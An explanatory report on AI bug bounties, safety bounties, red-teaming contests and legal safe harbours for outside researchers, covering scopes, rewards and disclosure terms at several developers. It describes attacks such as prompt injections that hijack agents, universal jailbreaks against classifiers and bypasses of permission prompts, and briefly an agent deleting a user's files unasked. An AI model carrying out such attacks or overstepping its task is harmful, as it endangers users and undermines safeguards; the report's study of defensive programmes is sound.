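# Bug bounties and government–researcher partnerships for AI safety

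## What bug bounties and research partnerships are, and how they reached AI

A bug bounty is money a company offers to outsiders who find and report a qualifying fault in its product. Bounties can run for a few weeks or stay open for years. Software firms have used them for more than a decade. Companies that build large AI models have used them since 2023, at first for ordinary security holes and later for harmful behaviour by the models. Over the same years, governments set up institutes that work with developers to test new models, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI). Both bounties and government testing assume that no developer finds every fault in its own system.

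### How a software bounty works

Google runs one of the largest programmes, and *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) describes it from the inside. The company publishes rules and a table of maximum rewards, arranged by the type of vulnerability and how much damage it could do. When a researcher sends in a report, Google's security engineers triage it by checking it, grading its severity and sending any real bugs to the product team that can fix them. Most reports lead to no bug, but one report may yield several, and reviewers merge duplicates. They also set the final reward, adding a bonus for a well-written report and making a deduction if the attack works only under narrow conditions.

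A bug bounty gives a firm more people looking for flaws than it has on its own staff. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow*, a 2016 analysis of bounty programmes, found that the number of vulnerabilities discovered depended mainly on how many researchers had enrolled. In 2023 and 2024, 487 people found the 957 distinct vulnerabilities that Wang and colleagues counted in Google's main programme and its cloud offshoot, or about two each. Bounties also bring in a wider range of skills than most security departments could hire. Some of the people who reported bugs to Google work for other companies, some hunt bugs full time and some are academics, and in 2023 Google's programmes together paid researchers in 68 countries.

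A bounty also gives people a lawful way to report the flaws they find. CERT, the vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, notes in its disclosure guide that vendors are not the only ones who discover flaws in their products. Someone else will find the flaw anyway, and without a reporting channel that person may publish or sell it. Published rules also matter to the researchers. *Making Markets for Information Security*, a 2022 study of bounty platforms, points out that researchers prize the right to publish a finding after the fix because it proves their skill to employers, and that without stated terms they cannot tell which firms will allow publication or pay fairly.

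Organisations that run bug bounties waste a good deal of time reading invalid and duplicate reports, which *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem* (Akgul et al., 2023) identifies as the model's persistent inefficiency. Platforms such as Bugcrowd and HackerOne grew up partly to reduce this waste by matching programmes with bug hunters.

### The vocabulary

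Security engineers, safety engineers and AI researchers brought their own terms to this work, and the terms overlap. The first four definitions below follow *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which defines the terms for a shared system of reporting AI flaws. The examples are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw | Conditions or behaviour that allow someone to violate a policy, written or implied, on an AI system's safety, security or other unwanted effects | A homework helper for children gives out drug doses |
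| Hazard | Conditions that may lead to an incident (the safety engineer's word) | A medical chatbot tends to underrate chest pain |
| Vulnerability | Conditions that may lead to an incident (the security professional's word) | A login fault opens other users' conversations |
| Incident | A real event that caused harm, loss or a policy violation | The medical chatbot told a man having a heart attack to rest |
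| Red teaming | Deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its flaws | A virologist spends a week trying to get dangerous advice from an unreleased model |
| Jailbreak | An input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should refuse | A user obtains instructions for a poison that the model had just declined to give |
| Universal jailbreak | One method that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of forbidden requests | The same method works on nearly every question in a list of banned ones |
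| Prompt injection | Instructions hidden in content that an AI agent reads, which aim to make it act against its user | Text on a web page causes a browsing agent to send its user's emails to a stranger |
| Classifier | A separate filter that reads a model's inputs, outputs or internal activity and blocks what it judges harmful | A filter cuts off an answer that has begun to describe how to grow a pathogen |
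| Coordinated disclosure | Reporting a flaw privately to those who can fix it and publishing after an agreed time | A researcher tells the developer in March and publishes in June, after the fix |

"Hazard" and "vulnerability" have the same definition here and differ only in who uses them. In Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the catalogue that software security relies on, "vulnerability" means only an exploitable weakness that damages a component's confidentiality, integrity or availability. A chatbot that insults its users has no vulnerability in that sense, and such cases are largely why the broader word "flaw" is needed.

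### What changes when the product is a language model

An engineer can usually check a conventional bug report by following its steps and watching the program fail. A language model's output is partly random, so the same request may fail nine times and succeed on the tenth. When OpenAI (2026), the developer of ChatGPT, opened a bounty for safety problems in March, it required that a reported prompt injection work at least half the time. This threshold keeps triage manageable, but it excludes an attack that works one time in five, which could still succeed often for a criminal who tries it on thousands of people.

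A more awkward problem than randomness is that everyone expects learned models to make mistakes. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) uses the example of a spam filter. A report that the filter missed one email is nearly useless to the vendor, and even thousands of missed emails may call for little more than new training data. But a report of an easy, repeatable way around the filter is valuable. Other AI outputs are unacceptable to a developer even once, so somebody has to decide how serious each report is.

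Fixing a model also differs from fixing ordinary software, where a programmer who finds the faulty line can change it. Cattell and colleagues write that fixing a model may mean retraining it, altering its architecture or redefining what it is for. Outsiders often cannot confirm that the fix worked, because companies serve most consumer models over the internet and users cannot see which version they are using.

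The same flaw may also exist in a competitor's product. Longpre and colleagues call flaws "universal" if they can affect many general-purpose systems at once. They observe that companies do not share reports with each other by default, so the finder has to contact each vendor separately. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) likewise warns that failures may transfer between models and that fixing them may involve several parties.

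Finally, what counts as harm depends on somebody's policy. Hardly anyone disputes that a leaked password is a security failure, but whether a frank answer about lethal drug doses is a failure depends on whether the product serves toxicologists or teenagers. Cattell and colleagues therefore define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's declared intent and scope. Under this definition, a developer can reduce its count of flaws by declaring very little. The definition in the table also counts implied policies, which makes this harder to do but leaves more room for argument over what the policy was.

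Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, set out the case against giving AI special treatment: a command that leaks private data is a vulnerability, whether it works through a database or a language model. Companies seem comfortable with this reasoning. In the policies of the 264 AI vendors studied, AI flaws that the vendor defined by a broken security goal, such as access to another customer's data, were in scope 91% of the time. Only three of the 11 mentions of jailbreaks put them in scope. Google's stated reasons for excluding jailbreaks were that they affect only the user's own session and that full mitigation may be infeasible. The first reason holds for a model that swears on request, but it is much weaker when the user gets help towards a weapon, because that puts people outside the session at risk.

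### From a proposal to a White House commitment

Software bounties grew out of hostility between vendors and the outsiders who embarrassed them. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, proposed to carry the arrangement over to AI before the same hostility set in. The report had 59 authors and began at a workshop in April 2019. Its general subject was how outsiders could check what developers claim about their systems. On bias and safety, the authors wrote, people unconnected with a developer had too little incentive to look for problems and no formal process for reporting them, so complaints surfaced in the press and on social media. They recommended that developers pilot "bias and safety bounties", and listed what a pilot would have to settle:

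- how much to pay for problems of different scale and severity;
- how to solicit and judge submissions;
- how to disclose the findings in good time;
- what sort of interface would let people report problems in a deployed system;
- how to handle reports and put fixes into service;
- how to avoid perverse incentives, such as drawing talented people into badly specified work.

Brundage and colleagues warned that some properties of a system might stay hidden even with a bounty on them, and that there might be too few bounty hunters to give strong assurance. They also suggested that a developer might pay for a finding it cannot fix, because an accurate account of a system's limits is useful to the people who rely on it. Later programmes have been slow to take up this suggestion. Under its 2026 safety bounty, for example, OpenAI will consider a reward for a flaw outside its listed categories if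 the report points to discrete steps for fixing it.

A shorter version, *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021), appeared in *Science* the next year. Avin, Belfield and colleagues observed that much of what the public knew about harm from AI came from academics and journalists, who had limited access and often poor relations with the developers they wrote about. By then they could cite a real example of a bounty, which Twitter had offered that July for finding biases in its image-cropping algorithm. They added that bounties do not relieve developers of responsibility, and that developers should also spend more on finding problems before release.

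Brundage and several of his co-authors worked at OpenAI when they wrote the 2020 report, but the company's first bounty excluded the kind of problem they had in mind. OpenAI (2023) announced it on 11 April as a security bounty, run through Bugcrowd, with rewards from $200 to $20,000. The programme's rules, which TechTarget quoted, excluded the content of prompts and responses unless it had a verifiable security effect, on the grounds that model safety issues are not "individual, discrete bugs". Within a day, more than 500 people had signed up. Pringle (2023), in *OpenAI will pay you to join its 'bug bounty program'*, reported 14 accepted vulnerabilities in that time and an average payment of $1,287.50, or about $18,000 in total if all 14 were paid. Enrolment later passed 4,500. Bugcrowd's Ellis told The Record, for *ChatGPT's maker has over 4,500 hackers looking for bugs*, that the early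 response was "noisy" and that many newcomers were not yet finding anything critical.

The US government took up the idea in July 2023, three months after OpenAI launched its bug bounty, when seven companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Under the fourth commitment in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they would either set up "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" for the responsible disclosure of weaknesses such as unsafe behaviour, or include AI systems in their existing bug bounties. On a plain reading, a company could meet this commitment by adding a chatbot to a security bounty that pays nothing for unsafe answers. The commitments covered only models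 more powerful than any then on the market, and the one on bounties specified no payment amounts, deadlines or legal protection for researchers.

Vendors' policies did change afterwards. The earliest mention of AI that Piao and colleagues found in a vendor's policy was an exclusion by Tripadvisor in December 2018. Updates stayed rare until 2023, when seven companies revised their rules on AI flaws, and at least twenty did so in 2024. The White House may have contributed to this increase, but so may the addition of chatbots to many products in those two years. Of the nine vendors most welcoming to AI reports, only three cite the voluntary commitments or similar frameworks in their policies.

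### Who pays, who sees the results, who can act

The 2023 commitments covered bounties, contests, external red teaming and information sharing with governments. Three working arrangements have come out of this period, and they distribute money, knowledge and power differently.

| | Company bounty | Public contest | Government testing with a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The developer | The organiser and its sponsors, who may include developers | Taxpayers fund the institute; the developer contributes access and staff time |
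| Who sees the results | The developer and any platform it hires | The organiser and judges, and often the public later | The institute and the developer; the public sees what they release |
| Who can act | The developer | The developer of the tested model | The developer; the institute can also advise its own government |

In a bug bounty, the developer writes the rules, judges the reports and controls publication. Pringle reported that OpenAI's 2023 rules, for example, required hunters to keep their findings confidential until the company's security team authorised release. Although hunters are outsiders, the public may never learn what they found, so readers can infer very little about a product from a lack of published flaws.

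A contest can let someone other than the developer judge the findings. At the Generative Red Team 2 event at the DEF CON 32 hacker conference, participants received a document stating the model's intent and scope and had to show statistically that the model fell short of it. An independent panel settled disputes. Longpre and colleagues regard the event as proof that outsiders can do structured testing at scale. Contest organisers can publish what they learn, but they cannot retrain a model that belongs to another organisation.

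Government testers are not paid by the developer, and they can use specialists and classified knowledge that a public programme could not. However, they need the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model. Under the White House text, companies committed to external red teaming for biological, chemical and cyber risks. They also agreed to "work toward" sharing information with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. The text gave no official the power to delay a release because of test results.

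## Choosing which failures to pay for, how much, and who may take part

A bounty's organizers must settle its scope first, because hunters spend their time where they can get paid. Safety bounties lack the long list of familiar flaw types that security bounties can draw on. On 25 March 2026, almost three years after starting its security bounty, OpenAI opened a separate Safety Bug Bounty for problems that could lead to real harm but aren't security vulnerabilities.

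### What OpenAI's safety bounty covers

OpenAI sorts eligible flaws into three groups. The first concerns agents, AI products that browse, write code or send messages on a user's behalf. OpenAI pays for a prompt injection that takes over a victim's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak the victim's private information, provided the attack works at least half the time. It also pays if one of its agents carries out a forbidden action on OpenAI's own website at scale, or takes some other harmful action, as long as the hunter can show plausible and material harm. Hunters may test agents that connect to outside services through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to other software, but must obey those services' terms.

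The second group covers OpenAI's own secrets, such as model outputs that reveal proprietary information about how the model reasons. The third group, on accounts, covers ways to bypass controls on automated use, manipulate the signals OpenAI uses to decide whether to trust an account, and escape a suspension or ban. These two groups mainly protect OpenAI, though bans can also help protect the public by stopping people caught misusing a model. A flaw that gives someone access to data or features beyond their permissions belongs in the security bounty, and staff pass reports between the two programmes.

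OpenAI does not pay for general jailbreaks, such as getting a model to use rude language or repeat what anyone could find with a search engine. It does pay for jailbreaks in private programmes that cover a few kinds of harm, including help with biological weapons.

According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*, every report must describe a flaw in the design or implementation of an active OpenAI product. An attacker must be able to abuse the flaw to cause material harm, and there must be clear steps to fix it. Bounty hunters who need a victim for a demonstration must use their own test accounts.

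### How five other developers draw the line

OpenAI's competitors exclude much the same things from their public programmes. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, last revised on 20 October 2026, covers the consumer versions of its Copilot assistant. Anthropic posted its current security policy on HackerOne on 7 May 2026. Meta's *Looking back at our bug bounty program in 2024* (2025) invited reports of "integral privacy or security issues" in its language models, and Meta's scope page uses the same wording. xAI set out its rules in a security file with an expiry date of June 2026. Google started a dedicated AI programme in October 2025, and SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reported its scope.

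| Developer | Pays for | Does not pay for | Where other reports can go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Abuse and security flaws in its AI products | Prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues | Google still invites reports of these, without a reward from this programme |
| Microsoft | Flaws in Copilot with a direct, demonstrable effect on customers' security | Harmful or false content; prompt injections that affect only the attacker; leaks of the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) | Its reporting portal, under the label "AI derived harm" |
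| Meta | Privacy or security flaws in its language models, such as ways to extract training data | Model behaviour with no effect on privacy or security | Other feedback channels |
| xAI | Flaws with a demonstrated security impact | Jailbreaks, prompt injections and flaws that hunters can exploit only against themselves | The AI safety team's e-mail address |
| Anthropic | Vulnerabilities in its infrastructure and code | Jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations | An e-mail address for model safety reports |

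The companies differ most over prompt injection. Microsoft will pay for injections that harm someone other than the attacker. In its first criteria for AI reports, Google (2023) similarly accepted injections into tools whose output directly affects a victim. SecurityWeek lists prompt injections among the exclusions from Google's 2025 programme but describes the excluded problems as "content-related", so an injection that steals someone's data may still qualify as a security flaw.

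A report can also go unpaid when one company's product uses another company's model. Copilot relies partly on OpenAI's models, and Microsoft tells hunters to report flaws in those models to OpenAI. OpenAI's public safety bounty excludes general jailbreaks, so someone who jailbreaks Copilot because of a weakness in the underlying model may get nothing from either company, although Microsoft considers some out-of-scope reports under a separate standard policy. 0DIN, a programme that Mozilla founded, partly fills this gap by paying outsiders $500 to $1,000 for jailbreaks of other companies' models, but it cannot repair those models.

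Developers also decline to pay for problems they already know about. Microsoft excludes any pattern of vulnerability for which it is working on a broad fix. Anthropic has warned hunters about ways to bypass the step where Claude Code, its programming agent, asks the user's permission to run commands. The company is preparing a general fix, so it will probably close new reports of these bypasses as duplicates. This saves money, but a product can have a serious weakness while its bounty receives few valid reports of it.

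### Why developers want flaws they can reproduce, rank and fix

Triage engineers who cannot reproduce a flaw have nothing to give the product team. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains that even a well-written report with a clear screen recording is sometimes not enough to reproduce one. Closely related models respond differently to the same prompt, and a flaw may vanish and come back as the company adjusts a model. When a prompt fails, the engineers cannot tell whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the behaviour is rare. To have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in a hundred attempts, they would need about 300 attempts.

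OpenAI's threshold of 50% removes most of this work, because an attack that meets it will almost always succeed at least once in ten attempts. Hunters should still aim higher than the threshold. If a reviewer requires five successes in ten attempts, an attack with a true success rate of 50% will fall short 38% of the time, compared with 5% for an attack that works 70% of the time.

Requiring material harm keeps a company from paying for every rude answer and gives reviewers a way to rank the remaining reports. Jailbreaks that affect only the user's own session are hard to rank this way, and Google excludes them partly because they affect no one else's session.

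The demand for a discrete fix comes from the purpose of a bounty, which is to get things repaired. ITPro quotes OpenAI saying it "cannot reward requests for general product improvements". OpenAI refused to pay for model safety issues in 2023 for similar reasons. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* reported that investigating those issues also took a great deal of specialist research.

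Google's staff say jailbreaks also create a problem of duplicates. Google pays the first person to report a bug, so reviewers have to decide whether two reports describe the same one. With ordinary software, they can often look for a shared cause in the code. But two jailbreaks with different wording may exploit the same weakness or different ones, and nobody may know which. If reviewers treat each rewording as new, Google could go on paying indefinitely. If they treat all jailbreaks as one flaw, only the first person to report one would be paid.

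These rules are sensible, but they exclude several kinds of harm that matter to the public, including bias. Suppose a recruitment assistant ranks applicants with foreign names slightly lower than equally qualified applicants. Each ranking may look defensible on its own, and the bias appears only in the average over hundreds of comparisons. Nobody is attacking the system, and the remedy may be to retrain the model. Even a carefully documented report of this bias could fail OpenAI's conditions.

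Bug bounties usually don't pay for reports of false information. Google's 2023 criteria put misleading or factually incorrect content in a user's own session out of scope, and Anthropic excludes hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Such errors can still be dangerous. If a chatbot gives a patient wrong advice about mixing two medicines, it can seriously harm the patient without any security failure. The developer might correct that answer, but a bounty hunter could probably produce another wrong one within hours.

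Harm that builds up over long use is harder still to report. A lonely user might come to rely on a chatbot over several months, or a user with delusions might receive a little more encouragement in each conversation, even though no single message breaks a rule. A triage engineer cannot reproduce months of use, and a researcher could not ethically harm someone to demonstrate the problem.

The last gap concerns agents that misbehave without being attacked, for example by deleting a user's files when asked to tidy a folder. OpenAI's published categories seem to allow such reports, since they include other harmful actions by its agents. But the general conditions that ITPro reported require a flaw that an attacker can abuse. A bounty hunter with such a case would be wise to ask OpenAI before spending much time on it.

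A bounty need not cover all of these. It is a good way to find one striking failure but a poor way to measure an average, so a company that wants to know how biased its model is would learn more from a systematic study. But most of the other routes in the table are unpaid, so outsiders have less reason to spend weeks on them. Google said in its first-year review that it planned to give selected researchers grants to study some out-of-scope problems, including jailbreaks. Grants suit questions that have no discrete answer because they pay for the work whether or not it produces a bug.

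### What the rewards are

OpenAI has raised its security rewards several times. ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward* reports that the top award rose from the original $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025. The increase of 2 November 2026 kept that maximum and mostly raised the rewards below it. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical flaws rose more than fourfold on average. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn up to $30,000 before bonuses, and an exceptional one up to $100,000.

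The widely quoted figure of $172,000 depends on three bonuses that multiply one another. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* gives a multiplier of 1.30 for a flaw in a recent feature and 1.15 for a high-quality report, with a further bonus for hunters in the top tier of a loyalty scheme. The total of $171,925 implies that this last multiplier is also 1.15:

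$100,000 × 1.30 × 1.15 × 1.15 = $171,925

The same multipliers explain another of OpenAI's examples, a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click. According to Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*, the reward for such a flaw would rise from $6,500 to $51,577, which is the $30,000 maximum with all three bonuses. A newcomer who sends an excellent report about an older feature would get at most $34,500, still more than five times the old sum. Clubic notes that OpenAI offered both examples as illustrations and had not paid the $171,925 to anyone.

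Punto Informatico considered OpenAI's earlier rewards low by its competitors' standards, and mentions that researchers at Parameter Labs received only $5,000 for a flaw that let them read private chats. OpenAI applied the new, higher ranges to reports still awaiting a decision and promised to pay the difference on awards made in the previous 30 days. The company also plans short campaigns, with their own bonuses, to draw bounty hunters to new features.

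OpenAI pays far less for safety flaws. When the safety bounty opened in March, Quinn reported in the technology publication Digit that it would pay up to $7,500 for flaws in OpenAI's agents, compared with $100,000 in the security programme. The gap is hard to justify by harm alone. An attacker who hijacks a victim's agent and has it send out private files may do as much damage as one who breaks into the account, yet a flaw that allows the break-in can now earn four times as much before bonuses. OpenAI may offer less for each prompt injection because it expects to pay for many more of them than account takeovers. Hunters who can find both kinds of flaw will still notice the difference.

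Microsoft's rewards follow a similar pattern. For a complete report of a critical flaw in Copilot, it pays $30,000 if the attacker can inject code and $8,000 for "inference manipulation", one of the few categories specific to AI. It pays a tenth as much for an incomplete report, so a hunter who writes up a critical code injection badly can lose $27,000. Google's highest base reward is $20,000, or $30,000 with multipliers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. xAI pays from $250 for a minor flaw to $20,000 for a critical one. Meta pays between $500 and $300,000 across all its products, with the highest reward going to flaws such as one that lets an attacker run code on a victim's phone.

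Anthropic's public policy covers what counts as one finding in more detail than how much a finding earns. The only amount it lists is a discretionary $100 award for a report that leads to a documentation change, or for a flaw that a third party fixes with Anthropic's help. The company rewards the first report it can fully reproduce and pays once for several vulnerabilities that share an underlying cause. Hunters must supply a working proof, and Anthropic may close theoretical reports written by AI. It treats flaws in a research preview or beta as outside its core products for the first month after release.

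### One prize or payment for each finding

Most security programmes pay for every new flaw, so a bug hunter who misses one can look for another. A developer that wants to test whether a particular safeguard can withstand a determined attacker may instead prefer to offer one large prize for defeating it. The two arrangements attract different people.

If a hunter has a 2% chance of winning a $50,000 prize after 100 hours of work, the expected reward is $1,000, or $10 an hour. The hunter also has a 98% chance of earning nothing. To raise the expected rate to $50 an hour, the organiser would have to offer $250,000 or find a hunter with a 10% chance of success.

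Competition lowers the expected hourly rate further if only the first winner gets paid. Suppose 50 equally skilled hunters enter, each with a 2% chance of success working alone. The chance that at least one succeeds is 64%, but each hunter's chance of being first is only about 1.3%, which works out to $6.36 an hour. With 200 hunters, the chance that someone breaks the safeguard rises to 98%, and the expected rate drops to about $2.50 an hour. These figures assume that hunters succeed or fail independently, but in practice many will try the same ideas. Even so, an organiser can get thousands of hours of skilled work for at most $50,000, and people who need a steady income may stay away because the pay is so low and uncertain.

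Paying for each finding gives hunters a steadier return. A hunter who expects to find three valid jailbreaks in 100 hours, at 0DIN's lower rate of $500, would earn $15 an hour with much less risk of earning nothing. But this also encourages people to collect easy flaws when the organiser may care most about one difficult flaw.

A single prize can also lead hunters to keep useful information to themselves. Someone who gets past most of a safeguard but not all of it has no financial reason to report the method, and may prefer to save it for another attempt. Both of the large biology programmes try to correct this. OpenAI (2026) raised its reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000 on 9 July and said it might make smaller awards for partial success. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak, on a sliding scale that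 depends on how detailed and accurate the model's harmful answers are. OpenAI's partial awards are entirely at its discretion, so Anthropic's scale gives hunters more information about what they might earn, although Anthropic keeps its grading rubric internal.

Anthropic raised its maximum bounty from $15,000 in its 2024 round to $25,000 in its 2025 round, which it announced in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. When the Future of Life Institute compared seven developers in July 2025, it recorded no bounty for model flaws at xAI or at the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, and only unpaid early access at OpenAI.

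### Open entry and vetted entry

Anthropic's security bounty is open to almost anyone, except people on sanctions lists and residents of countries under US sanctions. Entrants to Microsoft's Copilot bounty need only a personal account. Open entry suits ordinary vulnerabilities because the organiser cannot know who will find one.

Some programmes restrict entry for practical reasons. Microsoft ran a bounty on the business version of Copilot from 17 February to 18 March 2026 and limited it to participants in Zero Day Quest, its live hacking event. It was more lenient about the quality of reports there, and offered at least $10,000 for a critical code injection even if the write-up was poor. Staff presumably have more time to sort out unclear reports when a small group works to a fixed timetable.

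The biology programmes restrict entry because the subject is dangerous. Applicants to OpenAI's programme give their name, affiliation and experience, must already have a ChatGPT account, and sign a non-disclosure agreement if the company accepts them. Anthropic also reviews applications as they arrive and requires a non-disclosure agreement. In return, it gives participants the set of harmful biological questions that a jailbreak must get the model to answer, and free access to a copy of its latest model with the same classifiers as the public version. They may use this access only for authorised testing.

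Vetting reduces the number of people looking for flaws, and earlier research on bounties found that the number of hunters largely determined how many vulnerabilities were found. Vetting can still be worthwhile if it selects the right people. In the example above, 50 hunters with a 2% chance each gave the organiser a 64% chance of seeing the safeguard fail. Twenty specialists with a 10% chance each would raise that to 88%. However, organisers have to guess who the specialists are. Affiliation and experience are easy to check, but a self-taught hunter with neither may be better at jailbreaking than a professor of microbiology.

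Vetting is also a weak barrier against determined criminals, who can attack a public model without the programme's permission. But it can protect what the organiser gives participants, such as the questions, free access and any early look at new safeguards. It also lets the company tell authorised attacks from real ones. Anthropic wants to know whether its monitoring can detect jailbreaks, and a list of known testers makes that easier to judge.

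### Secret findings

Participants in Anthropic's biology programme may tell people that the programme exists and that they belong to it. Without the company's express permission, they may not reveal the questions, details of the classifiers, information about the models under test or the names of other participants. They may not disclose any jailbreak either, even after Anthropic has fixed it. The company may store, share and publish their submissions indefinitely.

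These terms are much stricter than those for ordinary vulnerabilities. In its public security policy, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish their findings and asks them to coordinate the timing. Researchers must wait for Anthropic's written confirmation before publishing, and the policy sets no deadline for it, although it also refers them to HackerOne's disclosure guidelines. Google's staff summarise their position as "we buy bugs, not silence". They ask for reasonable notice so the company can fix a flaw, but do not try to control what researchers publish afterwards.

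There is a good case for treating biology differently. Publishing a working universal jailbreak could help someone get instructions for a biological weapon, and the harm might be irreversible. A fix at one company does not make the method safe to publish, because it may still work on a competitor's model or on an older model that people can run on their own computers. Even an account of a failed attack may help the next attacker learn what to avoid. The test questions also need to be kept secret, because a list of what a developer fears most is useful to people who want to cause harm. Developers could also train their models to refuse those questions without making the models safer overall.

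Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether the safeguards work. If Anthropic or OpenAI announces that a safeguard held, outsiders cannot see how hard the participants tried, how many had relevant skills or how the company graded partial successes. If it announces a fix, they cannot repeat the original attack to check. Anthropic decides what counts as a substantial amount of harmful information by its "sole criteria and discretion", even though it has the most to lose from a bad result.

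In its security policy, Anthropic promises never to stop researchers from reporting a similar vulnerability to another organisation. The biology terms contain no such promise. On a plain reading, a participant who discovers that the same jailbreak defeats a competitor's model needs Anthropic's permission before warning that competitor. The people best placed to spot a shared weakness could therefore be unable to report it to every affected developer. An organiser could solve this with a clause that allows confidential reports to those developers.

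The terms may also deter some of the people these programmes most need, since many researchers rely on publishing their findings to advance their careers. A higher reward partly makes up for this, but only for those who win one.

Much of the information that companies keep secret is not dangerous. A company could withhold every prompt and biological question and still publish how many people it admitted, their backgrounds, how many hours they worked, which version of the safeguard they attacked and how far the best attempt got. It could also ask an independent expert to repeat the successful attacks after the fix and report only whether they still worked.

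## Legal protection for outside researchers and duties on developers

Researchers who follow a bug bounty's rules have the company's permission to attack its product, but those who study problems the bounties leave out, such as bias and most jailbreaks, often have no such permission. Reid Southen, an artist, tested the image generator Midjourney and reported that it had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation.

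Southen and 22 co-authors wrote the main proposal for protecting such work, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, March 2024). The paper also reports suspensions at OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection during public-interest research, but it withholds most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity. Outsiders therefore can't tell how common the suspensions were or what provoked them.

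### What a researcher risks

The most likely penalty for researchers is losing an account. When Longpre and colleagues examined the terms of service of the leading AI products, the terms prohibited most research into jailbreaks and safeguards and let the company close an account without giving reasons. Users soon lost hundreds of dollars in unrefunded fees, and bans on their credit cards and e-mail addresses made it hard to start again. A researcher may also need the same account for unrelated work. The authors report that some researchers respond by choosing tamer subjects, such as testing text when images would be more revealing. This evidence comes from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues, and they acknowledge that it leaves out anyone deterred from doing the research at all.

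A lawsuit is less likely but would cost far more. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who enters a computer without authorisation or goes beyond the authorisation they have. Lawyers disagree about whether tricking a model with words counts as either. When OpenAI tried to have a copyright suit by the *New York Times* dismissed, it alleged that the newspaper had hacked ChatGPT to build its case.

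Many violations of that act are also crimes. In 2022 the US Justice Department adopted a policy that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, which it defined as work to test, investigate or correct "a security flaw or vulnerability". A study of whether a chatbot gives worse advice to women does not fit that definition well. The policy also does not stop a company from suing.

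The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) adds another risk. Section 1201 forbids people to circumvent technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, which can include software. A company can sue over a breach, and a wilful breach for "private financial gain" can be a crime. Researchers who test without permission in the hope of a reward might therefore risk prosecution.

The hardest case is material that is illegal to possess whatever the motive, above all sexual images of children, real or synthetic. The Hacking Policy Council, an industry group that lobbies for legal protection of security research, gave the example of a researcher who might need to check that a model refuses to make synthetic child abuse material. If the safeguard fails, the researcher holds an illegal image, and sending it to the developer as proof may be a second offence.

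In their 2026 survey of 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, Longpre and colleagues found specific guidance on this problem at only one, the AI Incident Database, though Google's bounty programme directs people to a separate channel for illegal content. Longpre and colleagues also built a reporting form that asks about child abuse material at the start. Anyone who answers yes is directed to the appropriate authorities and cannot submit the report through the form. This keeps people from spreading the material by accident, but it can't make the original test lawful.

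| Risk | Who could remove it |
|---|---|
| Suspended account | The developer |
| Lawsuit by the developer | The developer, by promising not to sue |
| Lawsuit by someone else | Legislators; the developer can only testify that the work was in good faith |
| Criminal charge for computer misuse or circumvention | Legislators, or prosecutors through a stated policy |
| Criminal charge for possessing illegal material | Legislators, and in some places prosecutors |

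### A legal and a technical safe harbour

Longpre and colleagues ask developers for two promises. One is a legal safe harbour, under which a company would not threaten or sue anyone who does good-faith research within its disclosure rules. It would treat the research as authorised under the computer-misuse act, make no claim under the DMCA and waive any of its own terms that forbid the work. If somebody else sued, the company would make it known that the researcher had acted in good faith.

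The technical safe harbour protects researchers' accounts. The company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers who follow the rules, would not restrict a study because the results might embarrass the company, and would reinstate accounts it had closed by mistake. It would also offer an appeal and an independent review of requests for access. A company that made only the legal promise could still end a project without going to court, by closing the researcher's account.

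In return, researchers would have to test only the systems in scope, avoid harming users or disrupting the service, and stop as soon as they came across someone else's data. They would also have to report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or longer if publication would break the law.

Both promises would cover any behaviour that the company's usage policy forbids, so a researcher could look for hate speech or dangerous advice as well as security holes. Under the proposal, the company also must not be the only judge of good faith. At the time, Anthropic and Meta both reserved "final and sole discretion" on that question, so a researcher who had just embarrassed either company would have had to rely on its goodwill.

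Longpre and a larger group returned to the subject in 2025 with *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which treats legal protection as one part of a system for reporting flaws. They called for standard flaw reports with rules of conduct for researchers, disclosure programmes with a broad scope and a safe harbour, and shared channels to send each report to every developer it affects. The combination makes sense, because protecting researchers from lawsuits doesn't improve safety if they have nowhere to send their findings.

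### What if an attacker claims good faith?

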